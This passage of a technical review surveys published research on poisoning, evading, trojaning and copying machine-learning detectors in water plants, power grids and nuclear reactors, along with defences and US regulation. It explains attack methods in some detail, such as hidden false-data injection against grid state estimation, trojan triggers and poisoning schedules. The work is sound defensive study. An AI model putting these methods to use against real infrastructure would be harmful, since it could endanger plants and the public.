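The team devised two algorithms. The interpolation algorithm tries a signal halfway between the normal one and the planned attack. If that signal would raise an alarm, the algorithm takes a smaller step. If not, the detector learns from the signal and the next step starts from there. The back-gradient algorithm works backward through the training process to calculate how each change to the poison would affect the trained detector's error on the planned attack, then makes the changes that reduce that error. In both algorithms, a poisoned sample is a stretch of signal covering at least one cycle of the process.

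The researchers tested seven attacks from SWaT, two similar ones from BATADAL and one from WADI. The detector monitored only the three or four signals most relevant to each attack. Since the SWaT recording does not contain the true readings during attacks, the researchers recreated the attacks on normal data. The table shows how many poisoned samples the interpolation algorithm needed, depending on how many consecutive readings the detector examined together.

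| False reading | 2 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings | 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT 3: level rises slowly* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| SWaT 7: level jumps too high | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| SWaT 16: level falls slowly* | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| SWaT 31: level drops too low* | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| SWaT 32: level jumps too high | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| SWaT 33: level jumps too high | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
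| SWaT 36: level drops too low | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| BATADAL: level too low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| WADI: falsified sensor increases chemical dosing | 1 | 2 | 3 | Failed |

*Alarm threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2.

At the lower threshold, the detector still caught attack 16 when it examined ten or more readings together. At the usual threshold, one or two samples were enough to hide the attack, because a slow change produces only a small error. The back-gradient algorithm also failed on attack 16 with ten or more readings, and it failed on attack 31 at every sequence length. It succeeded against the WADI detector with 30 readings, where interpolation had failed.

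These counts make the attacks look somewhat more practical than they are. In tests on artificial wave signals, many attacks needed several times as much poison as there was original training data. Kravchik and colleagues point out that natural changes in the plant could undo such a long campaign, or an operator might notice it. Knowledge of the detector also mattered. Poison prepared against an autoencoder and used on a convolutional network did not hide the attack in any of the 70 configurations, though it did reduce the error.

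A recording cannot show how a plant reacts to false readings, so the team repeated the attack on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. In one attack, the intruder adds a fixed amount to a flow reading for almost three hours. The controller closes a valve to compensate, and liquid collects in the vessel upstream. When the true reading returns, the valve opens, the liquid surges into the next vessel and the plant shuts down. The shutdown comes after the tampering has ended and in a different part of the plant.

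The poisoned samples also disturbed the process, which could set off an alarm on another signal or shut the plant down too early. To avoid this, the researchers used many simulated runs to train one model to predict how the process would respond and another to predict a shutdown. With these models, four to eleven poisoned samples were enough for each of four attacks. Three of the attacks then raised no alarms. The fourth raised 71, down from 349, but they came just before the shutdown, too late to serve as a warning. An intruder at a real plant would need an accurate simulator of that plant to do the same.

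Kravchik and colleagues propose three defences. The first is a lower alarm threshold, which on SWaT could fall to 0.05 without causing false alarms. The second is to examine longer sequences, which reduced detection performance by only 2 to 4%. The third is to run two detectors with different sequence lengths, either of which can raise the alarm. For one artificial attack, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against one detector, 5 against the other, and 62 against both together. All three defences slow poisoning, but none rules it out. A threshold as low as 0.05 may be unrealistic in a plant whose readings drift.

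Controllers designed from collected data have the same weakness. In simulations from *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), poisoned measurements produced a controller that made the system unstable, while the data's anomaly score stayed near zero.

### Attack records and false labels in the archive

An intruder who can alter the stored training data does not have to change it gradually, because there may be no alarm to avoid. The same corruption can happen by accident, for example if someone exports training data from the historian without noticing that it includes an attack.

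Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared eleven detectors trained on contaminated SWaT data. They added attack records to the normal training data, choosing them either at random or by how close they were to the average normal record. In a third test, they added random noise to some of the normal records. The contamination was 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the original training data. They then set each alarm threshold on clean data and measured the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine and has a maximum of 1.

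| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence of 30 records | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a record is compared with its neighbours | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles between a record and its neighbours | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
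| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | Error in rebuilding a record from a few overall patterns | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram score | How rare each value is on its own | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from large groups of records | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate a record from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
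| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre, ignoring extreme records | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The detectors that compare a record with its neighbours did well on clean data but degraded most. Adding 1% of random attack records reduced the nearest-neighbour score from 0.85 to about 0.34. Five similar records in the training data are enough for that detector to treat an attack as ordinary. Principal component analysis summarises all the data at once, so a few bad records affect it less. The noise had little effect on any detector, but the team tried only one strength of noise.

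The test probably exaggerates the collapse of the neighbour-based detectors. Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, so an attack record added to the training data could come from seconds before or after a test record. The result therefore applies best to an intruder who repeats an attack already in the archive. The more robust detectors, isolation forest and principal component analysis, missed 42% and 31% of the attack records even with clean training data, compared with 20% for the LSTM autoencoder.

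An attacker can also corrupt the labels used to train a supervised classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) reversed between 0 and 70% of the training labels in data from a simulated chlorination plant, which used hot water in place of chlorine. They used 120,000 records, half of them attacks. They trained two classifiers: logistic regression, which separates the two classes with a straight boundary, and a support vector machine, which can use a curved one.

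Reversing labels at random did little until about half of them were wrong, because most examples of each class still had the correct label and a classifier that follows the majority reaches the right answer. Targeted reversal chose the records farthest from the classifier's boundary, which are the clearest examples of their class, and it reduced performance with well under half of the labels reversed. It mainly caused missed attacks, whereas random reversal mainly caused false alarms. The support vector machine withstood more targeted reversal than logistic regression did.

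Changing even 10% of the training labels means altering 9,600 records, so the attacker needs extensive write access to the archive. A detector trained only on normal data has no such labels, but someone still decides which periods count as normal, and misclassifying a period has the same effect.

### Freezing a model or updating it

Operators can protect a model from poisoned updates by never updating it, but a frozen model may end up flagging most normal operation, as happened on SWaT. Shi and colleagues compared the two risks for the five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, another industrial dataset. They updated only the statistical description of normal errors, not the detectors. They recalculated it every hour from a 12-hour window of recent data and paused updates when alarms were unusually frequent.

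They measured the probability that a moment under attack scores higher than a normal moment, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This averaged 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with them, but some detectors changed much more. Updating raised the figure by 0.20 to 0.34 for three detectors on WADI and cut it from 0.887 to 0.518 for one detector on SWaT. One SWaT attack, though not designed to poison training data, lasts ten hours, long enough to fill most of the window, so updates can teach a detector to treat it as normal.

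The average rose to 0.809 when the team updated only where errors had been high for most of the recording. An operator could not apply this rule directly, because it relies on the whole recording, including what happens later. It also worked poorly on short batch processes, where updating improved results on only 5 of the 17 recordings for which the rule recommended it. A long attack also keeps errors high, as a worn pump does, so the rule can recommend an update during an attack.

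Filtering out data that raised alarms has a similar flaw. If a new pump changes the readings abruptly, the filter rejects most of the new normal data, so the detector cannot adapt. But the filter accepts poisoned data that changes in steps too small to raise an alarm.

A reasonable compromise is to retrain when there is a documented physical reason, such as a replaced pump or a changed set point, and to have a person approve the result. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* similarly suggests scheduling retraining based on recorded changes in process settings. If the readings drift and nothing in the maintenance log explains why, the operators should investigate before the detector learns from those readings. This is slower than nightly retraining, and a small utility may struggle to find someone qualified to approve each version.

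### Safeguards for retraining

**Provenance records** show where each piece of training data came from and who changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from four countries, recommends a cryptographically signed ledger that lets users add entries but not remove them. Whoever makes a change signs it. The agencies also recommend hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that reveal any later alteration.

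Such records would expose reversed labels or attack records that someone had added to the archive. They would not stop the intruder in the experiments by Kravchik and colleagues, who falsifies the reading before it reaches the PLC, so the ledger would preserve a false value. Software that searches for poisoned records is not yet a dependable substitute. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that researchers have tested such techniques mainly in academia and advises using them only as a last resort.

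Testing each retrained model on a fixed set of held-back data can catch false sensor readings that provenance records miss, provided the set includes attacks as well as normal operation. NSA advises verifying a model each time new data enters it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reports that this could mean several times a day for a system that learns continually, so operators would have to automate the test. The reference set also goes out of date as the plant changes. When a new version fails, someone has to find out whether the cause is a real change in the plant or corrupted data before replacing the old recordings. Staged attacks also cover only what the engineers thought of.

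**Staged release.** Operators can run a new version of the detector alongside the old one on live data before relying on it. If the old version raises an alarm and the new one does not, a person can check the equipment. The comparison should include an early version that engineers tested thoroughly, because gradual poisoning makes each version look much like the last. Operators can only do this if they control the release, which they may not if a vendor retrains the model elsewhere and installs it outside the plant's change control.

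**Rollback.** NCSC recommends version control for datasets so that an organisation can return to a known good state. The plant has to restore both the model and its data, because retraining a clean model on the poisoned archive would bring the problem back. It also has to keep versions from before the poisoning began, possibly weeks before anyone noticed, and the ledger can help find that date. The restored model may be out of date and raise many false alarms, so the operators need fixed alarm limits and manual checks until they have collected clean data.

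## Power grids: false measurements and the models that rely on them

Grid operators were checking sensor readings against one another decades before anyone trained an anomaly detector on water plant data. Their check, the residual test, is derived from the physics of the network, so it has no training data to poison. An intruder can still evade it, which can be proved in two lines. Researchers and some operators have since added learned models that forecast demand, predict whether the grid will stay stable, or detect attacks. These models also depend on data that someone might falsify.

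### State estimation and the residual test

A control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know about a grid, and its meters are imperfect. State estimation computes the most likely condition of the grid from the available readings. The main unknowns are the voltage angles at the buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. A voltage angle is how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. Power flows along a line from the bus with the larger angle to the bus with the smaller one, roughly in proportion to the difference.

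The estimate replaces missing readings from failed meters and gives other software its starting point, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021). One such program, contingency analysis, calculates what would happen if a particular line or generator failed. If it predicts an overload, staff can change the output of power stations in advance. A false estimate could lead them to make a harmful change or fail to act on a real danger.

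Suppose there are n unknowns and m readings, with m at least as large as n. Engineers often use a simplified "DC" model, in which the readings z depend on the unknowns x as follows:

z = Hx + e

H is a table of numbers with a row for each meter and a column for each unknown. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine these numbers. The last term, e, stands for the meters' errors. The least-squares estimate x̂ is the set of unknowns that fits the readings most closely, with more weight on the more accurate meters:

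x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Here W holds the weights. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those implied by the estimate. The test raises an alarm if the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), exceeds a threshold τ. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve, engineers can calculate the τ that gives any chosen rate of false alarms. After an alarm, the software typically removes the reading that fits worst and repeats the test until the remaining readings pass. This works well for a single broken meter, because its reading contradicts those around it.

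### False data that leave the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows H can get past the test with an error of any size. In false data injection, the attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings. Suppose a = Hc, where c is any list of changes to the unknowns. Then the new estimate and the new residual are:

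(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by c, but the residual is unchanged because the false readings match what accurate meters would send if the grid were in that other condition.

A grid with two unknowns and three equally accurate meters shows this. The first meter measures x₁, the second measures x₂, and the third measures the flow between the two buses, x₁ − x₂. The true values are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6, the meters read them without error, and τ is 0.05.

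| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimate of x₁ and x₂ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 and 0.40 | 0 |
| First raised by 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.13 and 0.47 | 0.12 |
| First and third raised by 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.20 and 0.40 | 0 |

If the attacker raises only the first reading, no pair of values fits all three meters. The closest fit misses each reading by about 0.067, which gives a residual of 0.12 and triggers an alarm. Raising the third reading as well removes the contradiction. In the notation above, c is then (0.2, 0) and a is (0.2, 0, 0.2).

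In a large grid, the attacker needs few meters because each unknown affects only the readings near it. Suppose every line has a meter at each end and every bus has one for the power that enters or leaves the grid there. Changing the angle at a bus with three lines then affects ten readings: six on the lines, one at the bus itself and one at each of its three neighbours. Liu and colleagues found in simulation that ten meters were enough in most cases to plant a chosen error in one unknown of a 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters. Ten meters scattered across the grid would be of little use, because the attacker needs the ones that the unknown affects.

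The attacker can also exploit the test's tolerance. If ordinary measurement errors produce a residual of 0.02 and τ is 0.05, false readings that do not quite fit Hc can add as much as 0.03 to the residual without causing an alarm. The journal version, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), uses this tolerance to introduce errors even where an exact hidden attack is impossible.

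### Learned detectors of grid attacks

Even when false readings agree with one another, a detector trained on past operation could flag them if they are unusual, for example if they imply that a small town is using twice its normal power at three in the morning. Many of these detectors are graph neural networks, which combine information from buses connected by a line. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* that an attack on such a model must also get past the older tests and the operators.

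In *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that locates damaged transmission lines. Their attacker disconnects or alters lines in one area, blocks the readings from that area and falsifies a few readings from the buses around it. The detector, which combines three neural networks, must identify the damaged lines from the remaining readings. The researchers simulated the attack on standard test grids with 30 and 118 buses.

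The attacker knows the local layout and has old measurements from the area, along with the detector's past outputs, obtained by eavesdropping. They know nothing about the detector's design and cannot send it trial inputs. The attacker uses the old data to train a copy of the detector, which agreed with 88 to 89% of the detector's decisions in the tests. A program then uses the copy to search for changes that hide damaged lines and make sound lines appear damaged. It can alter up to nine readings, each by at most 25%.

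| | 30 buses, before | 30 buses, after | 118 buses, before | 118 buses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.774 | 0.517 | 0.749 | 0.627 |
| Damaged lines missed | 30% | 44% | 25% | 33% |
| Sound lines flagged | 5% | 50% | 30% | 42% |

On the smaller grid, the false alarms may do more harm than the missed lines, because a repair crew would have little idea where to go with half of the sound lines flagged. Three false readings were enough to cause most of the damage on that grid, while random false data had much less effect. On the larger grid, three readings lowered the score by only 0.06.

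Even before the attack, the detector found every damaged line in only 258 of the 1,000 test cases on the smaller grid and 408 on the larger one. The attack made it miss at least one line in 74% of those 258 cases and 46% of those 408. The attacker also needs the detector's confidence scores for the right area, and a control centre might never send these over a link that an outsider could tap. Ren and colleagues suggest encrypting the scores or reporting them less precisely, so that they are less useful for training a copy of the detector.

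### Stability assessment

After a short circuit, a grid may recover within seconds or begin to collapse. Operators can simulate the outcome by solving the equations for the generators and loads, but this takes time and requires an accurate model of the grid. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) describes an alternative in which engineers train a neural network in advance on many example disturbances, so that it can classify a new one almost at once. The network's input comes from phasor measurement units, instruments that record voltages and currents many times a second against a common clock.

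*QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts whether voltages will recover. The model includes a small quantum circuit, which the team simulated on a desktop computer. They simulated 2,040 faults on a 39-bus test grid and used a generative network to expand the data to 10,000 examples. The model performed best with 0.09 seconds of readings, which is too short for anyone to check the readings before it answers.

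The attackers, who had either full or partial knowledge of the model, changed the voltage readings by at most 1, 3 or 5% of the normal voltage. The model classified 99.91% of cases correctly on true readings and 95.43% on average under three methods of attack, so errors rose from about one case in 1,100 to one in 22. The standard that Li and colleagues cite usually allows an error of about 1% in steady conditions, so they read it generously when they argue that changes of this size fall within the normal error of the instruments.

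Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish false "unstable" verdicts from false "stable" ones, a difference that matters to an operator. Li and colleagues intend an "unstable" verdict to trigger emergency measures immediately, so a false one could cut off customers for no reason. A false "stable" verdict could let a collapse continue.

An attacker may combine false readings with missing ones. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) describes a program that simulates this by slightly changing the voltage readings and then setting some of them to zero, as if a flood of network traffic had blocked them.

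### Load and price forecasts

Models usually forecast load (electricity demand) from past demand, the calendar and the weather. The weather data often come from an outside company, so an attacker may be able to falsify them without entering the grid operator's network.

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, studied what this could do after a blackout. Operators restore a local network in stages, and at each stage they need enough generation for the customers they reconnect. The simulated network had 123 buses and was divided into four microgrids, small grids that can run on their own. Each relied on one inverter to set the voltage and frequency and to absorb differences between planned and actual demand.

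The attacker can query the forecasting model but does not know how it works. The attacker raises and lowers each weather value slightly, compares the forecasts to find the most influential values, and then changes only those values in the 72 hours of data. The researchers drew up a restoration plan from the false forecasts and tested whether it would work with the true demand.

| Microgrid | Fewest changed values that caused failure | Stage that failed | Load not restored |
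|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did not fail | None | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | Third | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | Third | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | Second | 81% |

The plan reconnected customers in the same order with and without the attack. The failures occurred because the inverters could not increase output fast enough to meet the extra demand. In the fourth microgrid, the planned figure at the second stage was 2,822 kilowatts and the true figure was 2,844.

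That difference is less than 1%, which is smaller than many ordinary forecast errors. Chao and colleagues assumed an otherwise accurate forecast and a plan with almost no margin at that stage, so an unexpectedly cold evening might also have made the plan fail. Their result is stronger evidence of the danger of planning without reserves than of the attack's power. But it does show that the size of a forecast error is a poor guide to the harm, because the first microgrid withstood its error and the fourth did not.

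Some factories use price forecasts to decide when to run, so attackers could affect the grid indirectly by changing those forecasts. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) reports that two kinds of attack, both designed to be hard to notice, changed such forecasts significantly.

An attacker can also poison the demand records used to train a forecasting model. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates this by raising or lowering a random share of past values by a set percentage. A model trained on inflated records tends to predict too much demand, so the operator pays for unneeded generation.

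### What grid operators use machine learning for

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in use. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible customers. Both update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the results of seven types of model, and a further neural network helps in some extreme weather. Staff read the forecasts on an internal website and use them to analyse market problems, so the tools do not adjust equipment themselves.

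In August 2025 ERCOT was also developing a detector of abnormal electricity prices. Most such prices came from wrong inputs to the software that sets how much each power station produces. ERCOT's existing check used fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Those errors were accidental, but they suggest that deliberately falsified data might not be noticed quickly either.

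ERCOT lists many other possible uses. Learned models could speed up power flow calculations or flag readings that do not match a generator's specifications, and language models could recommend emergency actions to operators. The obstacles include incomplete and inconsistent data, staff with little training in machine learning, and limits on cloud computing under the CIP standards, North America's mandatory security rules for the grid. PJM (2024), which operates the grid in all or part of thirteen US states, likewise concluded from its own trials that AI had enormous potential but would take time to achieve it.

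European and US companies have also tried learned models for grid stability. Zhang and colleagues mention a set of tools for the European transmission grid that uses decision trees to support operators, and a similar method validated on the Entergy system in New Orleans. The French transmission operator RTE has explored running its network autonomously, so that software would control the grid directly instead of advising operators.

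Control-room staff have been slow to accept even ordinary automation. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that they want tools that are accurate, clear and available at all hours, and that let them take manual control if something goes wrong. This caution limits the harm a false forecast can do by itself. But staff who act on forecasts every day may stop questioning them, and they can reject a false one only if something about it looks wrong.

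### How much an attacker has to know and control

Liu and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles to their attack. The attacker must know H, which is normally available only in control centres and changes whenever a line goes out of service for maintenance or because of a fault. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The mathematics assumes the DC model, which becomes less accurate in large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

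The need for many meters is the weakest of these objections. An intruder who reaches the computer that collects the readings can alter them all there. *Optimal Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) explains how an attacker without that access can exploit the removal of bad readings. Suppose a hidden attack would require ten meters and the attacker controls six of them. The other four send correct readings that contradict the false ones, which sets off the alarm. The software then looks for the smallest set of readings whose removal makes the rest agree, so it discards the four correct ones and accepts the false estimate.

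Knowing H is a bigger obstacle, but the attacker does not need the whole matrix. To change one unknown, they need only its column of H, which describes the lines around one bus. Small errors in that column leave a small residual, and small residuals pass the test. Researchers have also designed attacks for cases where the attacker knows only part of the grid.

The full AC model makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Its readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is a set of nonlinear equations instead of a table of numbers. The attacker can add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings, and the estimate x̂ + c then fits the false readings as well as x̂ fitted the true ones. To do this, the attacker must know the current estimate x̂ as well as the equations. *Designing False Data Injection attacks penetrating AC-based Bad Data Detection System* (2020) is one of several works on such attacks.

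An intruder with that much access may have simpler options. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers cut the power by opening circuit breakers through the operators' control software. False data injection makes more sense for someone who wants to stay hidden, profit from electricity prices or conceal physical damage. The objection holds for most intruders, but it is less convincing for a patient, well-funded group that has already entered a control centre.

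It also applies less to learned models, because the attacker does not need H. In the forecasting study, the attacker needed access to weather data and to the forecasting service. In the study of damaged lines, the attacker needed local measurements and old outputs. Operators who add such models may therefore expose the grid to weaker attackers, unless they protect the new inputs as carefully as the meters.

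### Protected meters, changed settings and cross-checks

An operator can prevent hidden attacks on the DC model by protecting enough meters that their readings alone determine every unknown. Protection can include locked enclosures and cryptographic signatures on the readings. The attacker cannot change protected readings, so the entries of Hc for those meters must be zero, which is possible only if c is zero. In the three-meter example, protecting the first two meters is enough. If the operator protects only the first, the attacker can raise the second by 0.2 and lower the third by 0.2, and the resulting readings of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 agree perfectly.

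A 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles, so full protection would require protecting at least 299 meters, about a quarter of those in the test grid. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) describes earlier methods for choosing which sensors to protect. One is for operators with limited resources, but the paper notes that it does not consider the AC model. As in a water plant, signatures do not protect the readings after they arrive.

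**Changing the grid's settings** makes the attacker's knowledge out of date. Some devices can alter a line's electrical properties, which changes the numbers in H. If the operator adjusts the line in the example so that the same angle difference produces only 80% of the former flow, and we assume for simplicity that the angles stay the same, the true third reading is now 0.48. An attacker who does not know about the change still adds 0.2 to the first and third readings, which become 1.2 and 0.68. A third reading consistent with the other two would be 0.64, so the residual is about 0.03.

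With τ at 0.05, the test still misses this attack, but it would catch an error of 0.4. The defence therefore limits the size of a hidden error, and a bigger adjustment lowers that limit. If the operator halved the flow, the original attack would leave a residual of 0.08 and cause an alarm. But large adjustments push power onto other lines and may raise the cost of running the grid. An intruder who can watch the readings may also work out the new settings, so the operator has to keep changing them.

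Cross-checks compare the readings with the physics of the grid or with independent measurements. Ren and colleagues recommend testing whether the data given to a learned detector obey the power-flow equations. This test could expose their own attack, because their program limited the number, location and size of the false readings but did not require them to satisfy those equations. It would not expose false data of the form Hc, which satisfy the equations by design. To detect those, the operator needs an independent measurement, such as one from a phasor measurement unit on its own network or a neighbouring company's reading of a shared line.

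Forecasts need a different check, since no equation determines tomorrow's demand. An operator can compare weather data from two suppliers with readings from its own thermometers and investigate if they disagree. ERCOT notes that data may need stronger protection once a model uses them for critical decisions, even if nobody considered them sensitive before. Some false values will still get through, so plans based on forecasts have to tolerate errors. Chao and colleagues suggest relying more on other generators early in a microgrid's restoration after a blackout, so that the inverters that balance the microgrid have spare capacity for later stages.

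## Nuclear plants: studying attacks before a model is licensed

A company must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that a nuclear reactor will be safe and secure before it can get a licence to run it in the United States. An electricity company, by contrast, can start using a new forecasting model and correct its weaknesses later.

As of 2023, US plants used AI only for work that did not affect safety. Developers of small modular reactors and other advanced designs want to use it for more than that. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, explain that such reactors will have to support remote and autonomous operation. Learned models might then recognise a fault and decide whether to adjust the reactor or shut it down. The study, done at Idaho National Laboratory before any plant depended on such models, examines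 how someone could attack them.

### Six attack scenarios from Idaho National Laboratory

The laboratory gave six scenarios to teams at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Idaho State University. Undergraduates did most of the technical work. They built versions of four scenarios, two of which differed considerably from the original idea.

| Scenario | Attacker's aim | What the teams built |
|---|---|---|
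| Poisoning | Corrupt a model that runs on a reconfigurable chip | Reversed training labels, without the chip |
| Trojaned classifier | Hide a trigger in a model so that it misreports events in the reactor | A trojaned classifier of simulated reactor data |
| Backdoored training environment | Keep lasting access to the computers where engineers train models | No prototype |
| Evasion of access control | Fool the face recognition at a door to a sensitive area | Evasion of a classifier of reactor data |
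| Inference by an insider | Copy a model by recording its inputs and outputs | Copies of several models |
| Reprogramming of a surveillance model | Take over the model behind cameras that watch nuclear material | No prototype |

The reactor data came from two simulators of pressurised water reactors. Most of the models were designed to detect transients, which are departures from steady operation such as a failed pump or a broken steam line.

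The students found it easy to copy a model by feeding its inputs and outputs into free software that tries many kinds of model and keeps the best match. Their copies of one classifier, which distinguished eleven kinds of transient, agreed with it in at least 98% of cases. For a simpler model, 625 records and about five minutes of computing were enough to make a close copy. The students concluded that neural networks are harder to copy, but they tested networks trained on handwritten digits and artificial waves, not reactor data. They recommend protecting the records of inputs and outputs, because using a more complicated model only slows an attacker down.

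For the trojan, the students used a neural network that labelled simulated readings as steady or transient. They overwrote 12 readings with a fixed pattern of values and retrained the network to give a label of their choice whenever the pattern appeared. At first, the attack produced a false "transient" in about 75% of attempts and a false "steady" in 50%. After they corrected a mistake in their program, it worked in all 12 trials for "transient" and all 6 for "steady". Five or six readings were enough for consistent results, whichever readings they chose.

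The trojaned network still labelled ordinary data accurately, so a regulator could easily miss the fault. Suppose a trigger requires six independent readings, each within a chosen 1% of its range. An ordinary record then has a 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, chance of matching the trigger, and a test with a million records has about a one in a million chance of setting off the trojan. Real readings depend on one another, which changes the figure, but an attacker can choose a combination that never occurs in normal operation. A regulator therefore needs evidence of who trained the model and on what data, as well as its test scores.

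The student who worked on evasion attacked a network that identified transients from 27 readings and was right about 87% of the time. Using the fast gradient sign method, he made it label some transients as normal operation by changing the readings by 1% or less. Even larger changes did not work on other transients. One set of false readings also worked against a decision tree, a different kind of model. Of 12 sets he tried on a nearest-neighbour classifier, 7 caused an error but only 2 caused the intended one. An attacker who cannot see a plant's model might therefore cause mistakes without being able to choose them. The tests used individual records, so they do not show that an intruder could hide a transient for several minutes while the readings changed.

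The poisoning results are harder to interpret. Reversing labels steadily reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier but had no clear effect on a linear classifier that was only 72% accurate before the attack. In a related test, the student made small changes to the data the nearest-neighbour classifier was given to classify, and reported that accuracy fell from about 94% to 50%. The attack altered between 59 and 68 of the 503 records, which could lower overall accuracy by at most 14 percentage points, so the 50% probably refers to the altered records alone.

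Georgia Tech also connected a real PLC to one of the simulators to control a valve that feeds water to a steam generator. A set of models monitored the steam generator and recommended raising its temperature, lowering it, keeping it the same or shutting down. Even without an attack, the best classifier misclassified 4.4% of transient states as steady. When the students flooded the PLC or the simulator's computer with network traffic, the simulator crashed, so they could not collect data on what followed.

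Spirito and colleagues concede that many of the scenarios they wrote for these attacks, with bribed insiders and stolen badges, would be unlikely to succeed as described. The prototypes show that standard attacks also work on simulated reactor data, but they provide little evidence about whether an intruder could reach a model inside a guarded plant.

### The cyber rule and its guidance

Since 2009, the cybersecurity rule 10 CFR 73.54 has required US nuclear plants to protect the computers and networks involved in safety, security and emergency preparedness. The protection must withstand attacks up to the "design basis threat", NRC's definition of the attacker a plant must be able to resist. The rule does not prescribe a method, and plants can follow NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or NEI 08-09, an industry document that NRC has approved. According to NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements*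 (2026), all operating plants have fully implemented their cybersecurity plans.

Whether the rule covers a learned model depends on what the model does. It would cover a model that helps decide whether to shut down the reactor, but probably not one that predicts when an office air conditioner will need repair. Spirito and colleagues expect existing protections for operating systems and network traffic to remain useful. They think plants will also need protections specific to attacks on models, since even a secure computer can run a model that someone trojaned before delivery.

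In June 2026 NRC proposed to loosen parts of this system. A revised Regulatory Guide 5.71 would drop about 19% of its security controls so that it focuses on safety and security instead of general good practice. Applicants for new reactors could choose between 73.54 and a newer rule, 73.110, which matches the protection to the possible consequences of an attack. NRC wrote 73.110 for Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors that it completed in March 2026. Under 73.110, a small reactor that could release little radiation might need fewer protections than a large one. That approach is reasonable if the estimate of the consequences is sound, but an applicant that relies on a learned model to limit those consequences would have to consider what happens when the model is wrong.

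The proposal would also abolish a separate procedure for reporting cyber events. No plant has ever used it, and plants have instead reported such events through the general safety and security procedures. By contrast, Spirito and colleagues recommend adding a new class of event for learned models to the incident database, so that regulators can recognise attempts to corrupt a model or its data.

The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that NRC will also inspect cybersecurity less often, every three years instead of every two. Time spent on routine security inspections of all kinds will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* maintains that the goals of inspection are unchanged and that inspectors will concentrate on the most important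 issues.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, opposes the June proposal. Its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal is meant to save reactor owners money and would make attacks more dangerous. The group mainly worries about physical attacks. For learned models, the longer gap between inspections probably matters more than the shorter list of controls, because a model can change a great deal in three years.

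### Where existing rules do not fit learned models

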